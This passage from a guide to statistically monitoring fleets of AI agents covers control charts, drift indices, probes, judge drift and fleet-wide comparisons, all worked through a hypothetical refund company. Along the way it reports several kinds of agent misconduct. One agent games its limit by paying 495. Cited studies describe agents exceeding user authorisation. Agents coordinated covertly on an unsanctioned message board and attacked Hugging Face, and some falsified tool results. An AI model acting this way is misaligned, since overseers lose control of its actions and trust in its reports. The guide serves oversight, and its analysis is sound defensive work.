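With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, a pair of settings from the textbook chapter, the refund company's EWMA limits are 186 and 214. The table shows both charts for the first six days after a rise, starting from a CUSUM of 0 and an EWMA of 200.

| Day | Escalations | CUSUM (signals above 56) | EWMA (signals above 214) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216 | 6 | 203.2 |
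| 2 | 231 | 27 | 208.8 |
| 3 | 209 | 26 | 208.8 |
| 4 | 224 | 40 | 211.8 |
| 5 | 218 | 48 | 213.1 |
| 6 | 227 | 65 | 215.9 |

Both charts signal on day 6, although no single day's count came near the Shewhart limit of 242. By a standard approximation for normally distributed counts, this CUSUM takes about six days on average to detect a rise of this size and gives one false alarm in roughly 1,500 days. It therefore detects such a rise sooner than the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. A second sum, which adds up shortfalls below 190, could detect a fall.

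The CUSUM also helps to date a change. Its sum was last at zero just before day 1, so the rise probably began about then, and a supervisor can check which prompt, tool or type of claim changed around that day. The textbook chapter's estimate of the new level is the baseline, plus the allowance, plus the final sum divided by the number of days since the sum was zero. Here that is 200 + 10 + 65 ÷ 6, or about 221.

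Some software offers CUSUM under its machine-learning name, the "Page-Hinkley test." *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that the two are mathematically equivalent. Quality engineers express the allowance and threshold as multiples of the standard deviation, while the machine-learning literature barely discusses normal variation. The two fields also set the baseline differently. A team using a Page-Hinkley detector should therefore check its baseline and thresholds before relying on it.

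### Setting the false-alarm rate

A lower threshold detects drift earlier but gives more false alarms. A common approach, according to the statistical software company SAS, is to choose the allowance and threshold together so that the average run length is long when the process is on target and short after a change of a specified size. The table gives the textbook chapter's average run lengths in days, with its standard deviations converted into escalations for the refund fleet. The CUSUM here detects changes in both directions and uses slightly different settings, with an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5.

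| Lasting change | New average | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 207 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 standard deviation | 214 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 228 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 standard deviations | 242 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A Shewhart chart is faster than a CUSUM only for large changes, and many engineers run the two together. This makes sense for the refund fleet, since the Shewhart chart would catch a single disastrous day and the CUSUM would catch a small, lasting rise. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), the international standard for CUSUM charts, covers counts as well as measurements, so CUSUM suits rates of escalation or refusal. The EWMA part of *Control charts* recommends EWMA where testing is expensive or safety is at stake. The random audit meets the first condition, since each observation takes four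 minutes of a supervisor's time.

These run lengths hold only if the team knows the true baseline, but it has only an estimate. With 20 days of data, the refund company's average is uncertain by about three escalations either way (14 ÷ √20). If the true average is 203 and the team uses 200, its CUSUM will give a false alarm about once in 330 days instead of once in 1,500. The estimated standard deviation may also be too small, which makes the limits too narrow. In the textbook chapter's example, with 100 baseline observations, L had to rise from 2.938 to 3.384 to give 90% confidence that false alarms were as rare as intended. A team that runs many charts at once will need even stricter limits. Collecting a longer baseline takes only time.

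### When decisions are not independent

The figure of 14 is valid only if escalations are independent of one another. With agents, this assumption can easily fail, because a batch of similar letters may go to the same agent, or a note an agent saves in the morning may affect every claim it decides that afternoon.

Suppose any two decisions by the same agent on the same day have a correlation of 0.02. Nobody would notice so weak a link by reading cases, but each agent makes 100 decisions a day, and the effect accumulates:

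multiplier = √(1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02) = √2.98 ≈ 1.7

The standard deviation rises from 14 to about 24, and the three-sigma limits widen from 158–242 to 127–273. If the team keeps the old limits, it will get a false alarm about every 12 days instead of once a year, and its supervisors will probably learn to ignore the chart. With the correct limits, the Shewhart chart will take about 53 days to detect a rise to 220. The CUSUM needs a threshold of about 156 to keep its false alarms as rare as before, and will then take about 15 days instead of six to detect the same rise.

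Correlation matters even more when it extends across agents, which can happen when all 200 share a prompt or a storm affects claims throughout the fleet. A correlation of 0.0001 between every pair of the day's 20,000 decisions would widen the limits as much as a correlation of 0.02 within each agent would. The team does not have to estimate either figure, because the standard deviation of the daily totals already includes both effects.

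That shortcut fails if one day affects the next. When agents keep notes, a habit from Monday may persist on Tuesday, and a CUSUM will add up several similar days as if each were independent evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for language models it may be better to test whether behaviour has changed given what came before. In simple cases, the team could use the baseline period to estimate how well one day's count predicts the next, and chart the prediction errors.

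### Changes in a mix

Unlike the escalation rate, many indicators consist of several shares. Suppose the team records which tool an agent calls first for each decision. In the baseline, 70% of decisions begin with a policy lookup, 20% with the document reader and 10% with a check of past payments. This week the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%.

The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, reduces such a change to one number. For each category, the team multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results:

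PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| First tool | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy lookup | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 × ln(0.857) = 0.015 |
| Document reader | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 × ln(1.25) = 0.011 |
| Past payments | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 × ln(1.5) = 0.020 |
| Total | | | 0.047 |

By convention, a PSI under 0.1 means little change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means substantial change. The change here has a PSI of about 0.05, too low to trigger even a warning. But these thresholds ignore sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who showed that a suitably rescaled PSI follows a known distribution when nothing has changed. The size of PSI that chance could explain therefore depends on the sample size and the number of categories.

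With three categories and 20,000 decisions on each of two days, chance would push the PSI above 0.0006 only one time in twenty. The fleet's observed PSI of 0.047 is almost 80 times that, far more than chance would explain even with the correlation described above. For a single agent with 100 decisions on each day, the same threshold is 0.12 and the average PSI from chance alone is about 0.04, so a value of 0.047 would not be evidence of change.

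Another weakness of the index is that its formula divides by zero if agents start calling a tool they never used in the baseline. The team could put very rare tools in one category, but a tool that appears for the first time should trigger its own alert anyway.

PSI suits categories, but for continuous measures such as refund amounts, monitoring software usually applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). The test compares the share of values below each possible amount in the two periods and measures the largest gap. If 80% of refunds were below 450 last month and 74% are now, the largest gap is at least six percentage points.

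### Statistical and practical significance

A change is statistically significant if chance is an unlikely explanation for it, but a significant change may not matter in practice. With 20,000 decisions a day, a fall in first-call policy lookups from 70% to 69% between two days would be significant at the usual 5% level, but it might not affect any customer.

The fall from 70% to 60% is harder to dismiss because it affects 2,000 decisions a day. Agents may no longer need a separate lookup because a new document reader supplies the policy terms along with the letter, in which case the change is harmless. But they may instead be guessing the terms, which would be serious. A supervisor can probably tell which explanation is right by reading 30 of the affected traces, but not from any statistic computed from the mix.

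Statistical tests can also miss serious faults. The agent that pays ten wrong claims a day raises the fleet's error rate by only 0.05 percentage points. It is therefore best to decide in advance what size of change would matter for each indicator, as the team did with its 20 extra escalations, and then choose a test and a level of grouping that can detect it.

### The Agent Stability Index

A team could combine indicators into one score instead of charting them separately. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index (ASI) for this purpose. The paper defines drift as a progressive degradation of behaviour over many interactions, a narrower definition than any lasting change. It distinguishes three kinds. In semantic drift, output moves away from the original intent, as when a financial agent's reports begin to stress opportunities instead of risks. In coordination drift,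 agents work together less well, for example because a routing agent keeps choosing the same agents. In behavioural drift, an agent adopts strategies it did not have at the start, as would be the case with the refund agent that pays 495 to stay under its limit.

The index combines twelve dimensions in four weighted groups.

| Group | Weight | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
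| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools the agent calls; their order; the values it enters |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement rate; messages needed for a handover; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Output length; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The index averages the three dimensions in each group, then takes a weighted sum of those averages. Rath uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline and recalculates the index over rolling windows of 50. He counts the agent as drifting when the score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

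Rath's headline results all come from a simulation of 847 workflows, with synthetic labels for correct answers. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, which a refund agent would reach on its first day, and the success rate was 50.6% for drifting systems against 87.3% for stable ones. The limitations section refers to data from financial services, but the methods describe only simulated systems. The results therefore reflect the simulation's assumptions, and a company cannot use them to estimate how often real agents drift. The comparison between drifting and stable systems is also partly circular, because the index includes human intervention, which Rath also reports as an outcome that is worse in drifting systems.

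In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung ran 84,540 trajectories with real models from eight families. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward, which ended the run, or keep waiting. They plotted the share of runs still going after each step and measured how the risk of giving in changed over time. The reasons agents gave also shifted, from impulse in early failures to fatigue and cost in later ones. This is evidence that consistency can depend on how long a run has lasted, but a 20-step test of patience differs greatly from handling refund claims for months.

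Even with better data, the ASI would be an unreliable alarm. Suppose a refund agent changes its tool use completely, so that all three tool dimensions fall to 0 while everything else stays at 1. Its score would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so the index would never declare drift. If only the values it enters became unstable, which is where the 495 payments would show up, the score would be about 0.92. A quarter of the weight goes to coordination, which does not apply to agents that work alone. If the company scored those dimensions as perfectly stable, they would raise the total.

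Rath does not explain how to convert measures as different as an edit distance and a chi-squared statistic to a scale from 0 to 1, though the meaning of the 0.75 threshold depends on that conversion. The baseline of 20 interactions is also very short. At an escalation rate of 1%, about four agents in five would escalate nothing in their first 20 decisions. And because the index measures consistency, an agent that stops making a common mistake will lose points. The twelve dimensions are a useful checklist, but a supervisor would learn more from a small chart of each than from their weighted sum.

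### Finding the source of a change

Once a test signals drift, the team has to find out what changed, and the cause may lie outside the agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* lists user prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy as possible sources of drift. For the refund fleet, the possible sources are inputs, the model or prompt version, tools, memory and the AI judge that scores the decisions.

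Inputs are the easiest to check because the traces record the task type. Suppose 2,000 of the daily claims involve disputed documents and the rest are routine. The table shows two ways escalations could rise from 200 to 220.

| | Baseline | More disputed claims | Agents escalate more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims | 18,000 at 0.5% = 90 | 17,600 at 0.5% = 88 | 18,000 at 0.55% = 99 |
| Disputed claims | 2,000 at 5.5% = 110 | 2,400 at 5.5% = 132 | 2,000 at 6.05% = 121 |
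| Total escalations | 200 | 220 | 220 |

In the middle column, the agents treat each type of claim as before, and the extra work comes from the claims customers sent. In the last column, the mix of claims is the same, but the rate has risen for both types. The fleet total does not distinguish these two cases. Even the comparison by type can mislead if disputed claims have become harder, because the task label would not show the change.

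The team can next check the version fields. If the change began on the day prompt 42 replaced prompt 41, they can rerun some of the same claims with the old prompt. Introducing a new version to 20 agents before the other 180 also helps, since both groups then face the same weather and customers. But an unchanged version label doesn't rule out a change in the model. *The Dice Roll Method* cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's accuracy and style changed substantially between snapshots with the same version name. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also warns that a model can improve in one respect and worsen in another, for example by making up fewer facts but refusing more requests.

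### Probe tasks

A probe is a fixed task that the team reruns on a schedule to see whether the agent still handles it the same way. The refund company could choose 150 old claims with known correct answers and have an agent decide them every night, using a dummy payment tool so that no money moves. Because the inputs never change, they can't be the cause of a change in the results. Probes test the agents, unlike seeded cases, which test the people who review the agents.

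Running the probes under several conditions narrows down the source of a change. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) includes a test of the agent without its persona and memory of past episodes. The refund company could do the same, and run the probes with stored tool results instead of live ones.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
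| Live indicators | All probe results | Inputs |
| Probes with the agent's current memory | Probes with empty memory | Memory |
| Probes with live tools | Probes with stored tool results | Tools |
| Probes with empty memory and stored tool results | The judge's scores on old traces | Model or prompt |
| The judge's scores on old traces | The traces themselves | Judge |

Several sources can change at once, so the table is only a guide to where to look first.

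Probe results vary too, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The team needs to run the probes repeatedly on a single version to learn how much results normally vary. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* applies this to model changes, counting a difference as drift only if it exceeds the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

Repeating a probe has limited value, however. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that exceed what a user authorised during a task, ran its tasks four times. The overall rate at which agents did this varied little between runs, with a standard deviation under 0.02 for every model. When an agent exceeded its authorisation on a task at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of runs on average. If refund agents behave similarly, most repeats of a probe will give the same result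 as the first, and the company would learn more from 150 different claims than from 30 claims run five times.

Probes cannot cover a type of claim that did not exist when the team chose them, and their correct answers go out of date when the policy terms change. The team can hide some probes from the developers who tune the prompts. It can also replace a few probes each month, running the old and new ones side by side for a while so that results stay comparable over time. Agents might also behave differently on probes if something in the test setup distinguishes them from real work, so good probe results are not a reason to dismiss bad results from live cases.

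### Drift in an AI judge

If a team uses an AI model as a judge to score the agents' decisions, the judge can drift too. Suppose 2% of the fleet's decisions are wrong throughout the year. In March, the judge flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones, so the dashboard shows an error rate of 6.7% (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05). Then the judge's provider updates the model. By June, the judge flags only 60% of the wrong decisions and 2.2% of the correct ones, so the dashboard shows 3.4%, about half the March figure, even though the agents are just as error-prone as before.

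To detect drift in the judge, the team can keep a fixed set of old traces that people have already marked as right or wrong, and have the judge rescore them every week. The traces never change, so any lasting change in the scores beyond normal variation comes from the judge. The team should separately track the share of wrong decisions the judge flags and the share of correct decisions it flags, and rerun the set before accepting any new version of the judge's model or prompt.

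The fixed set needs to include many wrong decisions. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that if a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. She also shows that a high overall agreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. Two graders who pass every item agree perfectly but catch no defects. If two graders both pass 85 of 100 items, both fail five and disagree on ten, they have 90% agreement, but they would reach 82% by chance given how often each passes an item. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only about 0.44 in this case.

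People's standards can shift as well. If the supervisors who label new cases have become more lenient since March, a judge that has not changed will seem to have become stricter. They can check for this by occasionally relabeling some of the old traces without seeing the original verdicts.

### Rolling baselines and slow drift

A fixed baseline goes out of date. As the company sells new policies and claims change with the seasons, a chart based on March data will eventually signal every day for known reasons. A common solution is a rolling baseline, which compares each day with, say, the previous 20. It adapts to legitimate change, but also to the drift it is meant to detect.

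Suppose the agents gradually stop escalating hard cases, so that the average number of escalations per day falls by half a case each day, from 200 to 100 over 200 days. With a rolling baseline of 20 days, each day's count is on average only about five below the baseline, because the baseline is falling too. That gap is far inside the three-sigma limits and below the CUSUM's allowance of 10, so neither chart is likely to signal at any point in the decline. A CUSUM with the baseline fixed at 200 would signal after about five weeks, when the average was still around 183.

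A sudden change can disappear in the same way. If escalations drop from 200 to 170 overnight, a rolling chart must detect the drop within 20 days, before the whole baseline is at the new level. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for a simplified case and explain that it also applies to a CUSUM with a moving reference. They also simulated groups of agents that learned from one another as the correct answers to some questions changed. Fixed limits flagged this ordinary learning as a fault, while moving limits missed an agent that gradually began giving bad answers. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitoring method can fully avoid this trade-off.

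It helps to run both kinds of chart. The rolling chart catches sudden changes amid seasonal variation, and the fixed chart shows how far the agents have moved since somebody last checked that their behaviour was acceptable. When the fixed chart signals a change, a person should decide whether to correct the agents or accept the new behaviour as the baseline. Accepting it should require a sample of recent decisions that reviewers have found sound, and the company should record who approved the reset and why. Plotting successive baselines on one chart makes it easier to notice when small resets are adding up to a large change that no one approved.

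A CUSUM must restart after each signal, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes. If the team has just tried to fix a fault, it can restart the sum at half the threshold (28 at the refund company) instead of zero. By the textbook chapter's figures, this head start cuts the average time to detect a change of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.

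A new model or prompt version is a good reason to reset some baselines but not others. It may legitimately change the number of steps per decision or the mix of tools. But it doesn't justify accepting more wrong payments, so the baseline for the error rate should stay the same.

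## Finding patterns across many agents

A chart of one agent can show that its behaviour has changed, but supervisors have to compare agents to tell whether the change is one of the many that happen by chance across a fleet every day, and whether other agents with the same prompt have changed too. Comparing 200 agents creates problems that a single chart doesn't have.

### Too many charts

If the refund company charts ten indicators for each of its 200 agents, it has 2,000 series to watch. With three-sigma limits, one chart gives about one false alarm a year, but 2,000 charts give about 5.4 a day. Reading 30 traces to check each false alarm would take about 160 of the team's 360 daily reviews.

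Much stricter limits would remove most false alarms, but also many real ones. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are false. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, named after the statisticians who proposed it, keeps this share below a level the team chooses, such as 10%. It needs a p-value for each series, meaning the probability of a departure at least this large if nothing had changed. The steps are:

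1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a threshold: its rank ÷ the number of tests × the chosen rate.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Flag that series and every series ranked before it.

Here are the five smallest p-values from ten tests, at a rate of 10%. The other five are all above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below? | Flagged? |
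|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.044 | 0.04 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.130 | 0.05 | No | No |

The procedure flags the second series, even though it doesn't meet its threshold, because the third meets its own. A plain 5% cutoff would have flagged the fourth as well. Dividing the 10% equally among the ten tests (the Bonferroni correction) would have flagged only the first.

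With 2,000 independent series and no real changes, the procedure raises a false flag on about one day in ten, instead of five false flags a day. However, it takes longer to detect a fault in a single agent. If only one series has changed, its p-value has to be below 0.10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.00005, to be flagged. Suppose an agent that normally escalates one case a day stops escalating altogether. A day without escalations has a probability of 37% even when the agent is working normally, so one such day isn't enough to indicate a fault. Ten in a row have a probability of about 0.00004, which is below the threshold. If 100 agents stopped escalating at once, the fleet total would halve and its chart would signal on the first day.

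The 10% guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation, but some of an agent's indicators move in opposite directions. A version of the procedure that allows for any kind of dependence makes every threshold about eight times stricter for 2,000 tests, so charting fewer indicators may be better.

### League tables and funnel plots

A ranking of agents from best to worst, which managers often want, can show large differences that are due only to chance. Suppose that all 200 agents are equally good, and that the company later reverses 5% of their decisions on disputed claims. If each agent decides 200 such claims in a month, the agent with the most reversals will typically have about 19 (9.5%) and the agent with the fewest about three (1.5%), a sixfold difference.

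It would also make useless repairs look successful. If the company rewrote the prompts of the ten lowest-ranked agents, their rates would probably fall the next month even if the new prompts were no better, because the bad luck that put them at the bottom would be unlikely to recur.

Rankings are even less reliable when workloads differ, because the agents with the fewest cases tend to fill both ends of the table. A funnel plot deals with this by placing each agent according to its number of cases and its rate, with limits around the fleet average that narrow as the number of cases grows:

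limits = average rate ± 3 × √(average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ number of cases)

Each refund agent makes 100 decisions a day, but some get many more disputed claims than others. The table shows four of these agents after a month.

| Agent | Disputed claims | Reversed | Rate | Funnel limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0–14.2% |
| 62 | 200 | 18 | 9% | 0.4–9.6% |
| 88 | 800 | 64 | 8% | 2.7–7.3% |
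| 151 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0–14.2% |

Agent 88 is the one to investigate because it is the only agent outside its limits, with 64 reversals where the fleet average would give 40. A league table would instead put agent 14 last and agent 151 first. Agent 151's perfect record is weak evidence that it is better than average, since an average agent would make no reversals in 50 claims about 8% of the time.

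The limits are based on the assumptions that the agents handle similar claims and that one decision doesn't affect the next. If 20 agents, a tenth of the fleet, fall outside the limits, the more likely explanation is that the limits are too narrow or the mix of claims differs. The team should fix that before blaming the agents.

### Partial pooling for agents with few decisions

A funnel plot shows which agents are unusual, but a supervisor may also want a sensible estimate for an agent with only 50 claims. Its own rate is too noisy, and the fleet average ignores everything known about the agent. Partial pooling combines the two, relying more on the agent's own record as that record grows:

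estimate = (reversals + k × average rate) ÷ (claims + k)

The team adds k imaginary average claims to each agent's record. The right k depends on how much the agents' true rates differ. If the standard deviation of those rates is about 1.5 percentage points, k is about 200, and each agent starts with 200 extra claims and ten extra reversals. The estimated rates are then 6.0% for agent 14, 7.0% for agent 62, 7.4% for agent 88 and 4.0% for agent 151. The three worst agents have changed order, and agent 88 now has the highest rate.

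Pooling can hide a new agent that is failing badly. If one had six reversals in its first 20 claims, its pooled estimate would be 7.3%, slightly better than agent 88's. A test on the agent's own figures would catch the problem, because an average agent would do that badly only about once in 3,000 times. Pooled estimates are therefore useful for deciding which agents to look at more often, but they should not replace the alerts. They also work only if the agents in the pool are comparable, so agents on a new version may need their own pool.

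### Failures with a shared cause

All these methods treat the agents as separate, but refund agents share models, prompts and tools, and a fault in one of these affects every agent that uses it. Agents with the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the company uses one agent to check another's work, their agreement is weaker evidence that the work is correct than it looks, especially when both run on the same model.

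A shared fault can also leave the fleet average unchanged. Suppose the agents normally refuse 10% of claims, and the company is introducing a new agent version, 3.2, and a new document reader. Each is a small improvement on its own, but together they fail because version 3.2 misreads the new reader's dates. The table shows one day's refusals.

| | Old reader | New reader | Both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
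| Version 3.1 | 900 of 9,000 (10.0%) | 470 of 5,000 (9.4%) | 1,370 of 14,000 (9.8%) |
| Version 3.2 | 470 of 5,000 (9.4%) | 160 of 1,000 (16.0%) | 630 of 6,000 (10.5%) |
| Both versions | 1,370 of 14,000 (9.8%) | 630 of 6,000 (10.5%) | 2,000 of 20,000 (10.0%) |

The fault is visible only when agents are grouped by both version and reader. The fleet total is exactly normal, and the totals for each version and each reader are within ordinary variation. The ten agents with both changes don't stand out individually either, because each refuses about 16 claims instead of 10, only two standard deviations above normal. Together, however, they refuse 160 claims instead of 100, which is more than six standard deviations above normal.

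The team can't check every combination, since four versions, six tools and eight task types already make 192. It is better to choose combinations in advance, starting with recently changed components, and to apply the same false-discovery procedure used for the other tests.

When several agents have already been flagged, the team can look for what they have in common. If nine of 12 flagged agents use the new reader but only 30% of the fleet does, the reader is the obvious place to start, because chance alone would produce a share that high only about once in 600 times. This comparison takes minutes, while reading the 12 agents' traces separately could take all day.

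### Comparing agents by their answers

Breakdowns like this require knowing which components each agent uses, but a company that buys agents from a vendor may see only their answers. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) proposes a method for this case.

The team asks every agent the same questions on two or more dates, several times each. A language model that turns text into numbers, called an embedding model, converts every answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The team then averages each agent's repeated answers to each question. The distance between two agents is:

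distance = √(sum over all questions of the squared difference between their average answers)

The same formula gives the distance between one agent's answers in March and its answers in June. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then plots each agent at each date as a point on a map with only a few dimensions, keeping the distances between points as close as possible to the measured ones. For 200 agents and two dates, the map has 400 points, and an agent whose answers have changed appears in a different position at each date.

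As with repeated probes, some movement is due to chance. To test a single agent, Bridgeford and Helm pool its answers from the two dates, randomly reassign them to the dates and measure how far the agent appears to move. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the agent appears to move at least as far as it did in the real data. To test a group, they compare all the agents' points on the two dates, then randomly swap the dates for some agents and compare again. The group test takes much less computation because it doesn't have to redraw the map each time.

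In simulations where about half the agents changed slightly, the group test's chance of detecting a changed agent rose from 55% to 90% as the population grew from two agents to 100. Each agent's position on the map depends on the other agents, and a larger population makes the map more stable. A general-purpose test that examined each agent separately detected fewer than 15% of changes of the same size. It also flagged 5–10% of the unchanged agents when it should have flagged 5%, while the group test stayed close to 5%.

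Bridgeford and Helm also tested the method on a real event, the COVID-19 pandemic. They built 99 agents on one small language model and gave each the tweets of a different member of the US Congress. The agents answered 100 questions on public health at 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, each time using only tweets posted by then. Since the model stayed the same, any change in the answers had to come from the tweets. If the method works, the largest shifts should come during the first two years of the pandemic. The agents also answered 100 questions on general politics and 100 on candy and chocolate, so that Bridgeford and Helm could rule out general changes in style or political opinion.

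On public health, the largest shifts clustered around the pandemic, with a rank correlation of 0.51 between the size of a shift and its closeness to April 2021 (p = 0.014). The correlation was 0.34 for general politics (p = 0.11) and 0.01 for candy. This is good evidence that the method responds to a real change in the agents' knowledge. The contrast with candy is much clearer than the contrast with politics, since the 14 dates give only 13 intervals. The agents also changed to some extent on all three topics, so a shift on its own doesn't mean anything important has happened.

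With the 150 probe claims and the 25 repetitions used in the Congress experiment, applying the method to the refund fleet would take 750,000 answers per date, more than the number of decisions the fleet makes in a month. With the 25 questions and ten repetitions often used in the group-level simulations, it would take 50,000. The single-agent test would also wrongly flag 10–20 of the 200 agents each time, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't correct p-values that are too low. Bridgeford and Helm offer a variant that brings false alarms down to about the intended rate but detects somewhat fewer changes.

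The method doesn't show which component caused a shift or whether the shift is harmful. It also treats each question as separate, so it doesn't suit agents that carry memories from one task to the next. Two answers that differ only in the amount, such as a refund of 495 instead of 540, would probably be very close together on the map. Comparing refund amounts directly takes less work and is more informative. The map is more useful for written explanations, where nobody knows beforehand what kind of change to look for.

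### Messages and handovers

Agents can also cause problems through their interactions. If the refund company had some agents read customers' letters and pass the facts to others that decide the claims, it could track four more indicators.

| Indicator | Formula | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Message volume | Messages between agents ÷ decisions | Harder claims need more messages |
| New paths | Pairs of agents in contact for the first time ÷ all pairs in contact | New agents always create new pairs |
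| Shared writing | Number of different agents writing to one shared location per hour | Some locations exist for this purpose |
| Handover failures | Handovers returned, repeated or missing a required fact ÷ all handovers | Falls when agents guess the missing facts |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a hypothetical example of an agent guessing missing details. A travel assistant passes on a request for a flight to Sydney without naming the departure airport or cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Both agents complete their tasks, so the records show no handover failure. If the handover is a form with required fields, blank fields stop the booking and a monitoring system can count them. A refund company's form could require the policy number, the cancellation date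 and the amount already paid.

Errors that pass from one agent to the next often remain in the final result. The same report cites a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received. A supervisor should therefore compare error rates by the agent that started the work as well as by the one that finished it.

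Agents can influence each other through shared files, so counting messages isn't enough. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, one agent referred to a 93-person contact list that did not exist. Another created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents ran on different companies' models. Recording which agent created each shared file, and from what source, would have made it much easier to recognise that the empty file was not evidence of a real list.

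No one has shown how well these four indicators predict harm in working fleets. Mirto and colleagues found that research on multi-agent systems relies mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of unplanned interaction between agents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but some of them found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal service for installing software. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reconstructs what followed from the message records and about 1,300 transcripts.

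Three hours after the first message on this unsanctioned board, on the evening of 8 July, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In those first three hours, each agent averaged about seven messages an hour. That might not have stood out on an agent's own chart, since the agents had a legitimate reason to use the service. But a count of the agents writing to the same place would have risen from one to 53. The coordination was also easier to see across agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to the same coordinating agent. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about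 20% to over 90% within hours.

Single agents' transcripts did contain warnings, and many mentioned the board openly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's monitors were not running on these tests. It also gives the company's own estimate, made in hindsight, that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One transcript could have revealed the board, but only the combined records show how many agents used it and what they were doing together.

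According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Grouping the agents by task would have shown that the unsolved tasks were a likely shared cause.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack, including some at group level. In late May, a team noticed an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to that board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents made the software service unavailable. The repair wiped the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents built a new board the next day. The technical report says that the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. They had treated a change in how agents interacted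 as a security fault in one service.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that combined separate security signals, and says the company afterwards used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

METR's investigators had six days on site, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and expect that some errors remain. They studied only agents that had used the board, so they can't tell from their data how those agents differed beforehand from the thousands that never used it. At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. A company should therefore also use the shared service's records to count messages, since those records don't depend on each agent's own trace.

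For the refund fleet, most of this monitoring would be simple. Agents that decide claims alone have no reason to write to each other, so the baseline for messages between them is zero. The first message would justify an alert without any statistical test.

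## Dividing review time among approvals, alerts and random samples

Charts and comparisons show supervisors where to look, but somebody still has to read individual decisions. The refund company's four supervisors can read 360 decisions a day, and escalations take up 200 of them. They can spend the other 160 reviews approving more actions beforehand, reading alerts or checking decisions drawn at random.

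### Which actions need approval

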